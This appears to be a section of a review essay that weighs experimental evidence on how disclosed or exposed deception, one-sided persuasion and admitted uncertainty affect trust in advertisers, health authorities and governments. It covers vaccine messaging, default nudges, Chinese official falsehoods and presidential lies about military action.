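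Such backfires seem to be uncommon. In *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) examined messages about how widely scientists agree on climate change. They concluded that the messages may provoke reactance in conservatives, but found no evidence across studies that the messages backfire. Messages that openly try to frighten people tend to work, with an average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour of about d = 0.29, and researchers have identified no circumstances in which they backfire. People can be annoyed by a message and still move a little in its direction. The better default prediction for an exposed campaign is therefore that people will discount its message, and separate evidence is needed to predict that they will move the opposite way.

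But these experiments tested how people react to a pushy message, not how they react to learning that a message was dishonest. Reactance would be a natural response for people who found out that someone had quietly steered a decision they thought was their own, but the usual reactance experiment does not create that situation.

### Finding out afterwards

A disclosure that comes after a message is closer to exposure than one that comes before it. Across sponsorship experiments, Eisend and colleagues found that credibility fell much more when people learned about the sponsor only after seeing the content (r = 0.42, equivalent to a d of about 0.9) than in the other experiments (r = 0.01, practically nothing). Attitudes to the brand also fell more after late disclosure (r = 0.35) than otherwise (r = 0.05).

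One explanation is that people who know about the sponsor in advance can allow for it as they read, whereas people who find out later have already been misled. However, the figure for late disclosure is based on only 15 results, and the comparison is between different experiments, which may have differed in other ways. For example, disclosure also reduced credibility much more in American samples (0.23) than elsewhere (0.03). The estimate of 0.42 therefore suggests that timing matters a great deal, but it is not a reliable measure of how much.

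Experiments on default options test timing more directly because they randomise it. A default is the option that takes effect unless a person chooses another, such as a pre-ticked box. Defaults are a common kind of nudge, which steers people without forbidding any options or changing what they cost. Krijnen (2018) argues that people often treat a default as an implicit recommendation and consider what the person who set it believes and intends, so a badly chosen default can work against its purpose.

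Steffel and two co-authors asked people to imagine choosing amenities for an apartment whose landlord had preselected some of them. Participants who learned the purpose of the preselection before choosing thought the landlord was more ethical, and were more willing to deal with him again, than those who learned it afterwards.

In a later experiment, researchers gave people online a real choice about whether to fill in an extra, unpaid questionnaire to help students with their research. For most participants "I agree" was already selected, which increased the number who agreed. Some learned about the tactic while choosing, some straight afterwards and some never. They then rated how fair, honest, trustworthy and manipulative the researchers were. Among the 758 people who passed an attention check, those who learned afterwards rated the researchers 0.43 points lower on a seven-point scale than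 those who learned while choosing (d ≈ 0.36).

This experiment compares openness with both undiscovered and exposed concealment. Participants who never found out gave almost the same ratings as those who knew from the start, so openness neither lost nor gained the researchers goodwill. The default was also just as effective when disclosed. Concealment therefore had no advantage even while it lasted, and it hurt the researchers once participants found out.

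The researchers then asked participants to leave an email address for another unpaid study. People who had found out late were about as willing to do so as people who had known from the start, although the experiment could have missed a drop of up to about 8 percentage points. In an earlier version with 415 people, participants could reverse their original decision, and only 10 did.

An experiment on medical decisions found a similar result. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, in *Warning* (2015), had people complete a hypothetical advance directive, the document that records which treatments a person would want when too ill to say. The forms had preselected answers that either accepted or refused life-prolonging treatment. Half of the participants learned about these defaults before filling in the form and half afterwards, and then everyone filled it in again with nothing preselected. The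 experiment recruited 216 *New York Times* readers and 543 alumni, and in a talk about it Hagmann (2014) raised the possibility that people told beforehand would resist the defaults and that people told afterwards would react against them. Carnegie Mellon University reports that the defaults still influenced final choices about specific treatments whether or not people had known in advance, but that people's general preference for comfort was too firm for the defaults to change.

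Despite this finding, participants may have trusted the researchers less than before. People may keep a decision because they have come to see it as their own, or because changing it takes effort, and still think worse of whoever steered them. *Transparency effects on policy compliance* (2019) reports three experiments on defaults, in which people opted out less when the person recommending the default was open about it. When he was not, they tended to find him less sincere and feel deceived. Participants who imagined discovering the default also opted out more than those who heard about it from him. This suggests that an organisation does better to reveal its own methods than to let others discover them.

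### When a government says it meant well

In March 2024, researchers in Japan ran a survey experiment on public policies with 2,791 people. Most of them faced a hypothetical decision about vaccination, organ donation or a low-salt meal, with one answer preselected. The researchers then told them that preselecting an answer leads many people to choose it, and asked them to choose again with nothing preselected. Of those who had accepted the preselected answer, 21% changed it. Some might have done so without the explanation, but the experiment couldn't test this because no group chose twice without hearing it.

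Comparing the explanations that different people received is more informative. Some heard only about the effect of defaults. Others also heard that the government had set the default for the public's benefit, or that a private party (a pharmaceutical company in the vaccination scenarios) had set it for its own benefit. The table shows how many of those who had accepted vaccination changed their minds.

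| Explanation after the choice | COVID-19 vaccine | Vaccine against another virus |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of defaults only | 12% | 7% |
| Government, for the public's benefit | 26% | 15% |
| Pharmaceutical company, for profit | 19% | 20% |

People who heard that the government had meant well were about twice as likely to abandon the choice as people who heard no motive, and about as likely as those who heard that a company wanted to make money. For food and organ donation, the explanation made no significant difference. The experiment can't separate the effect of naming the government from that of stating its motive, and the researchers suggest that distrust of experts after the pandemic may have influenced the answers.

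The experiment can test for backfire because a separate group made the same decisions with no default. Across the four scenarios, 58% of that group chose the recommended option, compared with 54% of those who had faced a default and then learned about it. That gap could easily be due to chance. Disclosure erased the default's effect, as discounting would predict, but did not clearly make people less likely to choose the recommended option than if there had been no default.

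In other circumstances, knowing who set a default has made it more effective. In experiments described in *Nudgeability*, students imagined choosing courses, and a default influenced their choices more when they knew that the university administration had set it. They could take it as advice from someone who knew the courses. People who already doubt a government's judgement on vaccines have less reason to treat its preferred answer as informed advice.

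### Advertisements that turned out to be false

Experiments on misleading advertising come closer to deception than experiments on preselected answers, which can steer people without deceiving them. In the advertising experiments, participants first believe a claim and then learn that it was misleading. Darke and Ritchie (2007) found that this made people respond less favorably to later advertisements, both from the advertiser that had misled them and from other advertisers. The distrust extended to companies in other regions, other kinds of products and other types of claims. According to Ray, the distrust remained when people saw new advertisements 24 hours later.

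Darke and Ritchie explain this as defensive stereotyping. After being fooled once, people assume that advertisers in general are dishonest, and so discount the next claim without examining it. This hurt even advertisers with superior products. If people responded to warnings the same way, ignoring all alarms to protect themselves from false ones, they would also miss the true ones.

People may become distrustful even when no one deliberately lied to them. Darke, Ashworth and Main (2010), in *Great expectations and broken promises*, studied products that fell short of people's expectations and found that the resulting distrust could extend to unrelated products and companies. An organisation that made an honest mistake might therefore face some of the same suspicion as one that lied.

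### From advertisers to public institutions

Almost everyone knows that companies want to sell things, so a note that a firm paid for a blog post corrects a small misunderstanding, and readers may still believe the post's claims. But someone who learns that a health ministry made up a figure has to revise her opinion of the ministry itself. The first doubts about a trusted source also weaken its warnings the most, and advertisers lost that kind of trust long ago. For both reasons, the average fall in credibility after disclosed sponsorship (r = −0.13) probably underestimates the fall for a public body whose deception is later exposed.

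Existing trust could also protect an institution. Herbst, Finkel and colleagues (2012) studied the disclaimers that announcers rush through at the end of advertisements, which can make the company seem to be hiding something. They argue that trusted brands are immune to this effect. But a fast disclaimer is only a hint, and people who trust a company can easily think of an innocent explanation. That is harder when a leaked memo shows officials agreeing to exaggerate. A good reputation may therefore help an agency survive rumours of manipulation but do little to protect it against proof.

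Defensive stereotyping may also work differently for public bodies. Darke and Ritchie's participants already had a low opinion of advertising. Some citizens have an equally low opinion of governments or activists, and an exposed deception would confirm it. Others have no such stereotype and might blame only the official or campaign responsible. An average across both groups would hide this difference, which could be large in a divided country.

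Few studies have tested the marketing evidence against these possibilities. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, consider the research's relevance to traditional advertising a strength, but argue that the field needs more theory to explain its findings and should also study other settings. Chen (2025), in *Advancing Theoretical Integration of Distrust*, describes research on distrust as fragmented into separate literatures on consumers, employees and users of online services.

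Most citizens would also learn of a public deception from the news, unlike someone who has just made the choice it was meant to influence. *And How Would That Make You Feel?* reports three studies in which people read descriptions of ways to influence a choice and imagined being subjected to them. They expected a default to leave them less autonomy and put them under more pressure than open persuasion would. When people actually encounter defaults, they have often seemed to mind very little. A method that hardly anyone minded at the time could therefore cause considerable offence once journalists describe it.

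## Experiments on health messages that hide or admit uncertainty

Health officials often have to recommend something before the evidence is complete. An official who says flatly that a vaccine is 60% effective, knowing that the true figure could be well above or below that, misleads people about how much anyone knows, even if 60% is the best single estimate. Researchers can study this overconfidence by varying how certain an official sounds about the same vaccine. They can then compare people who heard a confident message that proved wrong with people who heard about the uncertainty from the start.

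### A confident figure that proved too high

In November 2020, before most people had heard how well the COVID-19 vaccines worked, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues asked 328 UK adults to imagine a government health representative announcing a vaccine on the news (*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, 2022). Some heard the representative say, "I can confirm that the vaccine is 60% effective", and promise that it would significantly reduce infections and allow the government to lift restrictions. Others heard that the vaccine was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and that it would "hopefully" reduce infections. Everyone then imagined looking up the most reliable research a week later and learning that the vaccine was nearer 40% effective.

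Participants answered the same questions before and after this news. The table shows the effect size (d) of the difference between the two groups each time.

| Measure | Gap after the announcement | Gap after the 40% figure |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the representative | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| Confidence in the representative | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| Belief that the vaccine works | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Intention to get vaccinated | 0.01 | 0.20 (not significant) |

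Before the contradiction, the two groups gave almost identical answers, so the confident announcement brought no benefit even then. Afterwards, people who had heard the range scored higher on every measure, although the difference in vaccination intention could have been due to chance. Batteux and colleagues instead emphasise how far each group's scores fell. The confident announcement led to larger drops in both trust and vaccination intention (d = 0.34 for each). The figure for intention is larger than the 0.20 in the table because people varied less in how much their intention changed than in how willing they were to begin with.

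Admitting uncertainty reduced the damage. The test statistics in the paper imply that the drop in trust was about 60% larger after the confident announcement than after the uncertain one, and the drop in vaccination intention about 70% larger. Trust and intention still fell considerably after the uncertain announcement, perhaps because the cautious representative had also been wrong, as 40% lay outside the range of 50% to 70%.

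The two announcements differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't show whether the range, the explanation or the more tentative wording helped. The participants also started with little trust in the government's handling of the pandemic, averaging 2.13 out of 5 before the experiment. A more trusted government might have gained something from sounding certain, but it might also have had more trust to lose.

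A larger experiment supports part of this result. Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns surveyed 2,165 UK adults in December 2020 for *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*. Some read a manufacturer's estimate that its vaccine was 90% effective, and others read the same estimate with a range of 83% to 97%. Later in the survey, they all read that a few months of use had shown the vaccine to be 83% effective. A parallel version concerned serious side effects, with an estimate of 2 cases in 10,000, a range of 1 to 6 and an eventual figure of 6.

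Adding a range did not initially make people less willing to have the vaccine. The only negative effect was a 0.16-point drop in ratings of the vaccine's safety, on a seven-point scale, when the researchers also explained why they could not be exact about side effects. After the disappointing update on effectiveness, people who had seen a range were more willing to have the vaccine than those who had seen only a single figure. The difference for side effects was in the same direction but not quite significant.

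The range seems to have worked by making the bad news less surprising. Among people who had seen only the 90% figure, 80% said the vaccine had turned out a little less effective than they expected, and 11% said it was about as expected. Among people who had seen the range, these shares were 59% and 30%. The experiment shows that an honest range can protect willingness to act, but it can't confirm what Batteux and colleagues found about trust, because Stedtnitz and colleagues did not ask whether people still trusted the manufacturer.

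The review by Batteux and colleagues found mixed results for other kinds of forecast. After a terrorist attack, people found intelligence forecasters more credible if they had admitted uncertainty. Investors had less trust in financial forecasters whose confident predictions proved wrong, but they did not withdraw their money. When an unlikely geological event occurred, there was no evidence that it mattered whether the forecast had expressed uncertainty.

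### Drawbacks, vague reassurance and the next campaign

An official may know that a vaccine has a real drawback, not just that an estimate is imprecise. For this situation, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, compared vague messages with open ones that disclosed either good or bad features of a vaccine. They tested the messages on more than 13,000 people, half Danes and half Americans. According to Stedtnitz and colleagues, an open message might admit that the vaccine was less effective or less safe than a flu vaccine, while a vague one called it "sufficiently effective" or its side effects "acceptable".

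Openness about drawbacks made people less willing to accept the vaccine but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance either, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. Stedtnitz and colleagues describe openness about drawbacks as barely more damaging to acceptance than vagueness.

Even a small drop in uptake matters to an official who needs people vaccinated this month, because some of those who refuse may fall ill. The benefit of greater trust comes later, when someone else may be in charge. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* argues that long-term trust will be crucial if people need revaccinating or another health crisis arrives.

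Whether deception increases vaccinations overall depends on the chance that it is exposed. Suppose that 70 people in 100 would accept a vaccine after a misleading message and 66 after an honest one. A year later they need a booster, which 60 will accept if they still trust the authority and 50 if they have learned that it misled them. Deception gains 4 vaccinations now but loses 10 later if it is exposed, so it reduces the expected total if the chance of exposure is above 40%. An official who considers only this year's vaccinations would choose deception whatever the chance of exposure. If the misleading message gains nothing now, as with the confident announcement in the experiment by Batteux and colleagues, any chance of exposure reduces the expected total.

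However, a lie could raise uptake more than vagueness does. People told that side effects are "acceptable" may wonder what the message leaves out. A deceiver would give a precise but false figure, which they would have less reason to doubt. Petersen and colleagues compared open messages with vague ones, so their results can't rule out that a specific lie would have raised uptake until someone exposed it.

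### Official persuasion against balanced evidence

Many official messages contain no false statements but include only the facts that favour one choice, a mild form of spin. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared this style with balanced evidence in two randomised trials.

The first experiment, in April 2021, involved 2,928 UK adults under 50 who had not yet had a COVID-19 vaccine. About a third read a text adapted from the National Health Service website. It encouraged vaccination, called the vaccines "safe and effective" and listed minor side effects without saying how common they were. Another third read a balanced version that presented vaccination as the reader's choice. It gave the results of a typical trial and the frequency of side effects, stated that nobody knew how long immunity would last,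 and corrected rumours about DNA and fertility. The rest read the first text with a few sentences like those in the balanced version added.

Readers rated trustworthiness on a seven-point scale. The information scored 5.28 in the persuasive text and 5.39 in the balanced text, and the people who produced the texts scored 5.16 and 5.28 respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, and further analysis moderately supported the conclusion that there was no difference. The two groups were also about equally angry at what they had read and equally willing to be vaccinated. *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* reported two other British experiments in which detailed information about the vaccines also made no significant difference to people's intentions.

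In their second trial, Kerr and colleagues gave 1,034 UK adults either a balanced or a persuasive text about building a new nuclear power station. The persuasive text used extracts from government policy documents. This time readers found the balanced text more trustworthy (4.92 against 4.70, d = 0.17) and thought better of its producers (4.63 against 4.35, d = 0.20).

Supporters and sceptics responded differently, which the averages don't show. Before the experiment, Kerr and colleagues asked participants what they thought of the vaccines or of nuclear power. The table uses the coefficients from their statistical models to estimate how much more trustworthy readers with different views found the balanced information than the persuasive text. The differences are in standard deviations, and a minus sign means that readers found the persuasive text more trustworthy.

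| Reader's earlier view | Vaccine text | Nuclear power text |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation less favourable than average | +0.18 | +0.46 |
| Average | +0.05 | +0.22 |
| One standard deviation more favourable than average | −0.08 | −0.02 |

Sceptics trusted the balanced text more and argued with it less in their heads. Only the most enthusiastic supporters of vaccination, about 14% of the sample, found the persuasive text slightly more trustworthy, and they trusted both versions highly. The overall difference in the vaccine trial may have been so small because most participants already thought the vaccines safe and effective. One-sided messages therefore lose the most trust among the people a campaign still needs to convince, while supporters, who are likely to include the campaign's own staff, may not notice a problem.

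People who read the persuasive text about nuclear power trusted it less than others trusted the balanced text, but they supported the new plant more, whatever their earlier views. Everyone in the trial read a text before giving an opinion of the plant, so the researchers could not tell whether the persuasive text had increased support or the balanced text had reduced it. In either case, a campaigner who judged the texts only by support for the plant would choose the persuasive one and miss the loss of trust.

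### When admitting uncertainty does lower trust

Other experiments have found drawbacks to admitting uncertainty. Paul Han and colleagues had earlier asked people to imagine a new pandemic and a vaccine. Batteux and colleagues report that, in this experiment, uncertain messages about the vaccine, such as "we are not sure exactly how effective it will be", lowered both the intention to get vaccinated and trust in the communicator. *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty About the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Han, Scharnetzki and colleagues, 2021) describes a common reaction called ambiguity aversion, in which people who hear that the odds are unclear see the risk as greater, become distressed and put off deciding.

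The effect of admitting uncertainty on trust depends largely on how the speaker expresses it. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four experiments with texts resembling news articles and a fifth on the BBC News website. According to Stedtnitz and colleagues, saying in words that a figure was uncertain reduced trust in both the figure and its source, whereas giving a numerical range did not. A precise range may suggest that the speaker at least knows the limits of what could happen. *The effects of quality of evidence communication* (2021) similarly notes that ranges often have only very small effects on trust.

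People's reactions also depend on the reason for the uncertainty. Stedtnitz and colleagues cite reviews which found that people react worst to disagreement among experts and more calmly to limited data. Kerr and colleagues note that people trust a claim less when its authors admit that the research behind it is of low quality. That is sensible, because weak evidence deserves less belief. An agency that hides the weakness may keep more trust for a while, but by making people more confident than they should be.

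Messages meant to convey uncertainty in these studies can also be vague. Kelp and colleagues found that a highly uncertain message made people less willing to accept a vaccine, especially those who were already reluctant. But Stedtnitz and colleagues point out that this message gave no numbers, while the more certain one said that the vaccine was 100% effective against severe illness. Readers may have been reacting to the lack of information or to worse news, rather than to the uncertainty itself.

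In November 2025, under pressure from the Trump administration, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) replaced its website's statement that vaccines do not cause autism with one emphasising that science could not rule out a link. LISAvienna's *Communication from the US health authority CDC fuels scepticism about vaccines* describes an experiment by Robert Böhm and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, in which 2,989 American adults read the old text, the new text or neither. Those who read the new text thought side effects were more likely and were less willing to get vaccinated. They also trusted the CDC less and agreed more with arguments typical of science denial, such as demands for impossible standards of proof.

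Researchers have studied vaccines and autism extensively and found no link, so the new text gave readers a false impression of how much doubt remained. The result is therefore not evidence against honesty. *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) says that the study is not an argument against openness and that uncertainty should be in proportion to the evidence. An agency can mislead by exaggerating doubt as well as by hiding it, and in this experiment the exaggeration reduced trust without anyone exposing it.

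### The argument that lying increases trust

In *Lying increases trust in science*, the philosopher Byron Hyde (2025) describes a "transparency paradox" in which trust in science requires transparency, yet being transparent about science, medicine and government can reduce trust. Hyde argues that the effect depends on what the institution discloses, because good news increases trust and bad news reduces it. An institution that wanted only to maximise trust would therefore report only good news, and would lie if there was none.

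Conflicts of interest are one of Hyde's main examples in Bangor University's *Why being open about science can make people trust it less*. Many people believe that good scientists never have them, so a doctor who declares a payment from a drug company may seem corrupt, even though the payment might be harmless and declaring it is a sign of honesty. Hyde considers whether hiding such a conflict could be a "noble lie", told to preserve trust that scientists deserve. *Political polarization of trust in science* adds that researchers have linked compulsory disclosure by physicians to a fall in trust in science.

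Despite the paper's title, Hyde does not recommend lying. Hyde thinks the underlying problem is that people expect science to be infallible, and proposes teaching them how it really works so that ordinary failures no longer shock them. *Patients might distrust honest doctors* (Hyde, 2026) applies the argument to medicine and suggests that doctors choose cautious wording, set realistic expectations and build compassionate relationships with patients. This advice is close to the finding by Stedtnitz and colleagues that giving ranges softened bad news by changing what people expected.

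Petersen and colleagues found that telling people about a vaccine's drawbacks increased trust in health authorities, which directly challenges Hyde's rule that bad news reduces trust. The effect may depend on whom the bad news is about. Admitting a fault in a product shows honesty and does little harm to the speaker's reputation. Admitting a conflict of interest or a failed experiment shows honesty too, but it gives people a reason to doubt the speaker's motives or competence. If so, Hyde's rule should hold best for admissions about the speaker's own conduct, which are also the facts an institution has most reason to conceal.

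The argument also compares honesty with a lie that nobody discovers, so it leaves out the trust lost when a lie is exposed. Batteux and colleagues found that a confident announcement left people with less trust than a cautious one once they learned it was wrong, even though nobody had accused the representative of lying.

*Science becomes trustworthy by constantly questioning itself* (2025) offers a different reply. It concedes that opponents can exploit scientists' public self-criticism, but argues that hiding it would give up the practices that make science worth trusting. On this view, high trust is valuable only if scientists deserve it, so a survey showing higher trust after a concealment is not evidence that the concealment did any good. The paper does not dispute Hyde's psychological claims, and Hyde would probably agree with much of its argument.

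### A mistaken official or a dishonest one

Participants did not learn of a deliberate deception in any of the experiments on vaccine messages described above. In the experiment by Batteux and colleagues, the 40% figure came from new research, so participants could conclude that the representative had made an honest mistake or had relied on early data. Batteux and colleagues suggest that some participants may have felt the government was misleading them into getting vaccinated, but did not ask them about this. The loss of trust they measured therefore combines reactions to a mistake and to a suspected deception, in unknown proportions.

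A leaked memo showing that the representative had known the true figure would probably do more damage, because the representative could no longer claim ignorance. The extra loss of 0.34 standard deviations is better read as the effect of overconfidence than as the effect of exposed deception, which could be considerably larger.

Other features of the experiments could have made the losses look larger than they would be in real life. Participants learned of the contradiction minutes after the announcement. Over a real week, many would have forgotten the first figure, as Batteux and colleagues acknowledge, although newspapers might remind them. Participants also only imagined making a decision. Outside the experiments, people get advice from doctors, friends and relatives, whose opinion of a vaccine may matter more to them than one official's mistake.

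The effect of a single contradiction may understate what happens in a long emergency, when official advice can change many times. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2024) describes a survey of 763 people in Germany who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that what scientists and politicians had told them about COVID-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of these 265 people, 91% blamed communication they could not understand, and 61% felt that key information was missing, including about uncertainties and harms. People who already distrust vaccines may blame officials for doubts that began elsewhere, so the survey can't show that fuller information would have reassured them. But their complaints suggest that omissions can arouse suspicion even when nobody has proved a lie.

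An experiment could separate the reaction to deception from the reaction to error by having every participant hear the same wrong figure, then telling some that the official had believed it and others that the official had known it was wrong. The difference in trust between those groups would show how much more trust an official loses by deceiving people than by being wrong.

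## Survey experiments on governments caught in a falsehood

In the vaccine experiments, participants could always assume the official had made an honest mistake. Political scientists have tested cases where that is harder to believe. They show people a government's statement, reveal to some that it was false, and then ask what they think of the government. Many of these studies use vignettes, short descriptions of a situation that differ between groups only in the detail under study.

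Vignette experiments measure what people say they think, assuming the facts are as described. Every participant reads the accusation and answers a few minutes later. After a real scandal, many people never hear the accusation, and those who do may also hear the government deny it or read in a pro-government newspaper that someone else was to blame. Vignettes are therefore better for learning which features of a deception people object to than for predicting how much trust a real government would lose.

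### A false denial and a flattering figure

Governments sometimes deny bad news that later turns out to be true. In 2012 a Chinese vice-mayor, Wang Lijun, fled to a US consulate, and state security officers then took him away. His city's government announced that he was receiving "vacation-style treatment" for his health, a phrase that became an internet joke. *When "Fake News" Becomes Real* (Wang and Huang 2021) tested how such denials affect public views of a government, using a less dramatic rumour about car registration policy.

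Big Think's *Study* describes an experiment in which one group read the rumour, a second read the government's denial, and a third learned that an event had proved the rumour true after the government denied it. People who read the denial believed the rumour less than those who read only the rumour. Proof of the rumour reversed this effect and left people slightly less satisfied with the government's handling of car registration than those who had read the denial without learning of the proof.

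Three weeks later, Wang and Huang surveyed the third group again, together with some new participants. Both groups read a rumour and a government denial of it. The people who had earlier seen a denial proved false were much less likely than the new participants to believe this one, and they were less satisfied with the government.

Three weeks is a long time for a short text to keep affecting people. The experiments on misleading advertisements followed participants for only a day, and the effects of political advertising often disappear within days. However, people who return for a second survey may differ from people who are new to it, so this comparison is less secure than the one in the first survey. The new denial also resembled the old one, which is when Wang and Huang expected disbelief to carry over most readily. Their result shows that people remember a false denial when they hear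 a similar one, but people might still believe the same government on unrelated subjects.

Xiang and Neo (2024), in *Political Fact-checking and Its Effects on Public Attitudes*, studied real boasts by Chinese authorities that reputable sources had disputed. They surveyed 2,186 people, about half on the economy and half on air pollution. In each group, a third of participants read only neutral background. Another third also read the official claim, which was either that China's economy had grown by 6.7% in 2016 or that fine-particle pollution in Beijing had fallen by 4% in 2014, to 85.9 micrograms per cubic metre.

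The remaining participants read the claim and then a correction. The correction about the economy cited a lower estimate by economists, as well as central inspectors and local officials who had denounced faked growth figures in the north-east. The correction about pollution cited a team at Peking University that had put the true average at 98.57 micrograms, 15% above the official figure. The table shows the results in points on scales from 0 to 100.

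| Measure | Claim alone, compared with neutral background | Claim and correction, compared with neutral background | Change due to the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the economy | +8.7 | +5.4 | −3.3 |
| Support for the government (economy) | +6.6 | +4.1 | −2.6 |
| Belief in official economic data | not asked | not asked | −4.3 |
| Rating of air quality | +9.0 | +5.0 | −4.1 |
| Support for the government (pollution) | +9.6 | +7.0 | −2.6 |
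| Belief in official pollution data | not asked | not asked | −4.0 |

Even after the correction, people who had seen the claim supported the government more than those who had not. Xiang and Neo conclude that such states "do not face substantial political consequences" for deceiving their citizens. The correction did, however, reduce belief in official data. Xiang and Neo did not ask people who read only the background about this, so their study does not show whether that belief ended up higher or lower than it would have been without the claim.

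### How far the two experiments disagree

The two Chinese studies seem to reach opposite conclusions, mostly because they make different comparisons. Wang and Huang compared people who had seen a denial disproved with people who had seen it stand, which measures the effect of getting caught. Xiang and Neo found that support for the government fell by 2.6 points on this same comparison in both of their scenarios. Each fall narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), but it appeared in two separate samples, so a small real loss is more likely than no loss.

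The result that favours the government comes from comparing an exposed boast with no boast. Wang and Huang had no equivalent comparison for satisfaction, because they asked about it only in the two groups that saw the denial. Neither study included a government that told the truth by confirming the rumour or publishing the worse figures, so neither shows how much harm deception does compared with honesty.

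The difference between denying and boasting may also be real. A reader who learns that growth was below 6.7% can still believe that the economy grew, and has just been thinking about the government's achievements. After a failed denial, the reader knows both the bad news and that the government lied about it. The table fits this explanation, because the corrections removed less than half of the good impression that the claims had created. Psychologists call it the continued influence effect when false information keeps shaping people's opinions after they have read a credible correction.

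However, boasting does not always help a government. In *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda*, Huang found that crude, heavy-handed official messages could worsen Chinese citizens' opinions of the regime, although they also made people less willing to protest. The claims Xiang and Neo used were dry statistics, which readers had little reason to resent, so their finding is most reliable for boasts that sound plausible.

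The strength of the correction probably mattered too. An event proved the car rumour true, and a government can hardly claim not to know its own policy. Xiang and Neo's participants, however, had to choose between an official number and a rival one. They could decide that pollution is hard to measure, or blame local officials for the faked growth figures. Xiang and Neo acknowledge that their corrections may not have completely refuted the official numbers.

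Wang and Huang's first survey also asked about the handling of one policy, while Xiang and Neo asked about support for the central government in general. A falsehood about car registration gives people an obvious reason to think worse of how the government runs it, but one doubtful statistic is a weaker reason to withdraw support from a whole government, which people may value for jobs, order or national pride.

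People in an authoritarian state may also hide their opinions, even in an anonymous survey. If everyone were equally cautious, measured support would be too high in every group, but the differences between groups would still be accurate. Caution could explain Xiang and Neo's result only if people became more cautious after reading an official claim, perhaps because it reminded them what they were expected to say.

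Xiang and Neo looked for signs of pretended support among participants who did not belong to the Communist Party. In the economic scenario, non-members who read the correction were not significantly more supportive of the government than those who read only the background, which Xiang and Neo think might point to some pretended support. But the estimated difference was still 3.7 points, close to the 4.1 points in the full sample, and it lost significance mainly because the estimate was less precise. In the pollution scenario, non-members who read the correction were still 6 points more supportive. Participants in both studies were also willing to say that they doubted official statements. Fear may have inflated reported support, but it does not explain much of the contrast between the two studies.

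### Presidents who mislead the public about war

*Limited Spin* (Maxey 2021) reports three survey experiments on how Americans respond to presidents who mislead the public about military action. In the first, support for the president's policies fell when either outright lies or spin came to light. People may forgive spin more readily than lies, as Mearsheimer suggested, but spin still hurt presidents politically in Maxey's experiments. A government that misleads people with selected facts rather than false statements therefore can't assume that they will excuse it.

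Maxey's second experiment tested whether the threat, the president's intentions or the outcome changed how people reacted. A successful operation reduced the public penalty for misinformation but did not eliminate it. This tested the idea that good results excuse a lie under favorable conditions, because a military victory is much easier to see than a disaster that a lie prevented.

Good faith helped presidents even less than success did. Maxey reports that people punished presidents as severely for mistakes as for deliberate misinformation. If presidents get no leniency for a false claim they sincerely believed, they have little reason to expect any for a well-meant lie. Similarly, in Lupoli and his co-authors' story about a concealed security threat, the narrator's assurance that the official meant well did little to help the official.

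However, this result may partly reflect what Maxey measured. If a president sends troops to destroy a weapons factory that turns out not to exist, the operation has lost its purpose whether or not the president knew, so people have a reason to stop supporting it even if they don't want to punish anyone. They might still be more willing to believe the next warning from an honest president than from a dishonest one. Equal loss of support for a policy therefore does not imply equal loss of integrity-based trust.

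The finding weakens the assumption that, in the vaccine experiment by Batteux and colleagues, proof of a lie would have reduced trust in the government representative much more than the mistaken figure did. If people react to officials' mistakes as harshly as to their deceptions, the additional loss of trust could be small.

Yarhi-Milo and Ribar (2023), in *Who Punishes Leaders for Lying About the Use of Force?*, proposed that people judge leaders' lies by the standards they apply to lies in their own lives. They measured Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate and deceive others) and self-monitoring (a tendency to present oneself strategically). Most participants in their vignette experiment were willing to punish a president for lying, but those who scored high on either trait were far less willing, and in some cases did not punish the president at all. Further analysis supported the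 explanation that these participants found lying more morally acceptable.

This tolerance may help a deceptive government less than it appears to. Someone who thinks lying is normal has probably never assumed that presidents tell the truth. Exposure gives them little new information and little cause for anger, but they may also have discounted the president's warnings from the start.

### When supporters excuse their own side

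Maxey's third experiment found that the political damage from misleading people depends on party. Republican presidents who care mainly about their own base have the most freedom to mislead. This party difference may not extend to every kind of broken commitment. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf found in *Is There a Trump Effect?* that Republicans and Democrats punished Donald Trump about equally for backing down from international threats. Backing down can make a country look weak, which may trouble a president's supporters more than a lie that served their side.

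Supporters can excuse a politician's false statement without approving of dishonesty by deciding that the journalists who reported it as false are wrong, or that the politician believed it. Galak and Critcher measured both excuses in *Who Sees Which Political Falsehoods as More Acceptable and Why* (2022). Participants read that a fact-checker had identified the statement as false, which is closer to how people learn of political falsehoods in real life than having a narrator announce that a politician had lied. Both excuses were common, but even after accounting for them, Democrats and Republicans found their own side's falsehoods more acceptable.

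The kind of falsehood greatly affected how lenient partisans were. They were most lenient about policy falsehoods, which support something their party wants. One of Galak and Critcher's examples is Republican presidential candidate Ben Carson's claim that unemployment goes up every time the minimum wage does. Partisans were less lenient about personal falsehoods, such as invented stories about a politician's youth, and about falsehoods meant to stop eligible people from voting, although these could also help their party. Their leniency seems to have depended more on loyalty to the party's stated goals than on whether a falsehood helped the party.

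Galak and Critcher explain this by distinguishing two kinds of trustworthiness. A politician has general trustworthiness if anyone can trust him, and partisan trustworthiness if only his own side can. A falsehood can damage his general trustworthiness in everyone's eyes, but a falsehood about policy also signals that he is committed to the cause. His supporters then think better of his morals, even outside politics.

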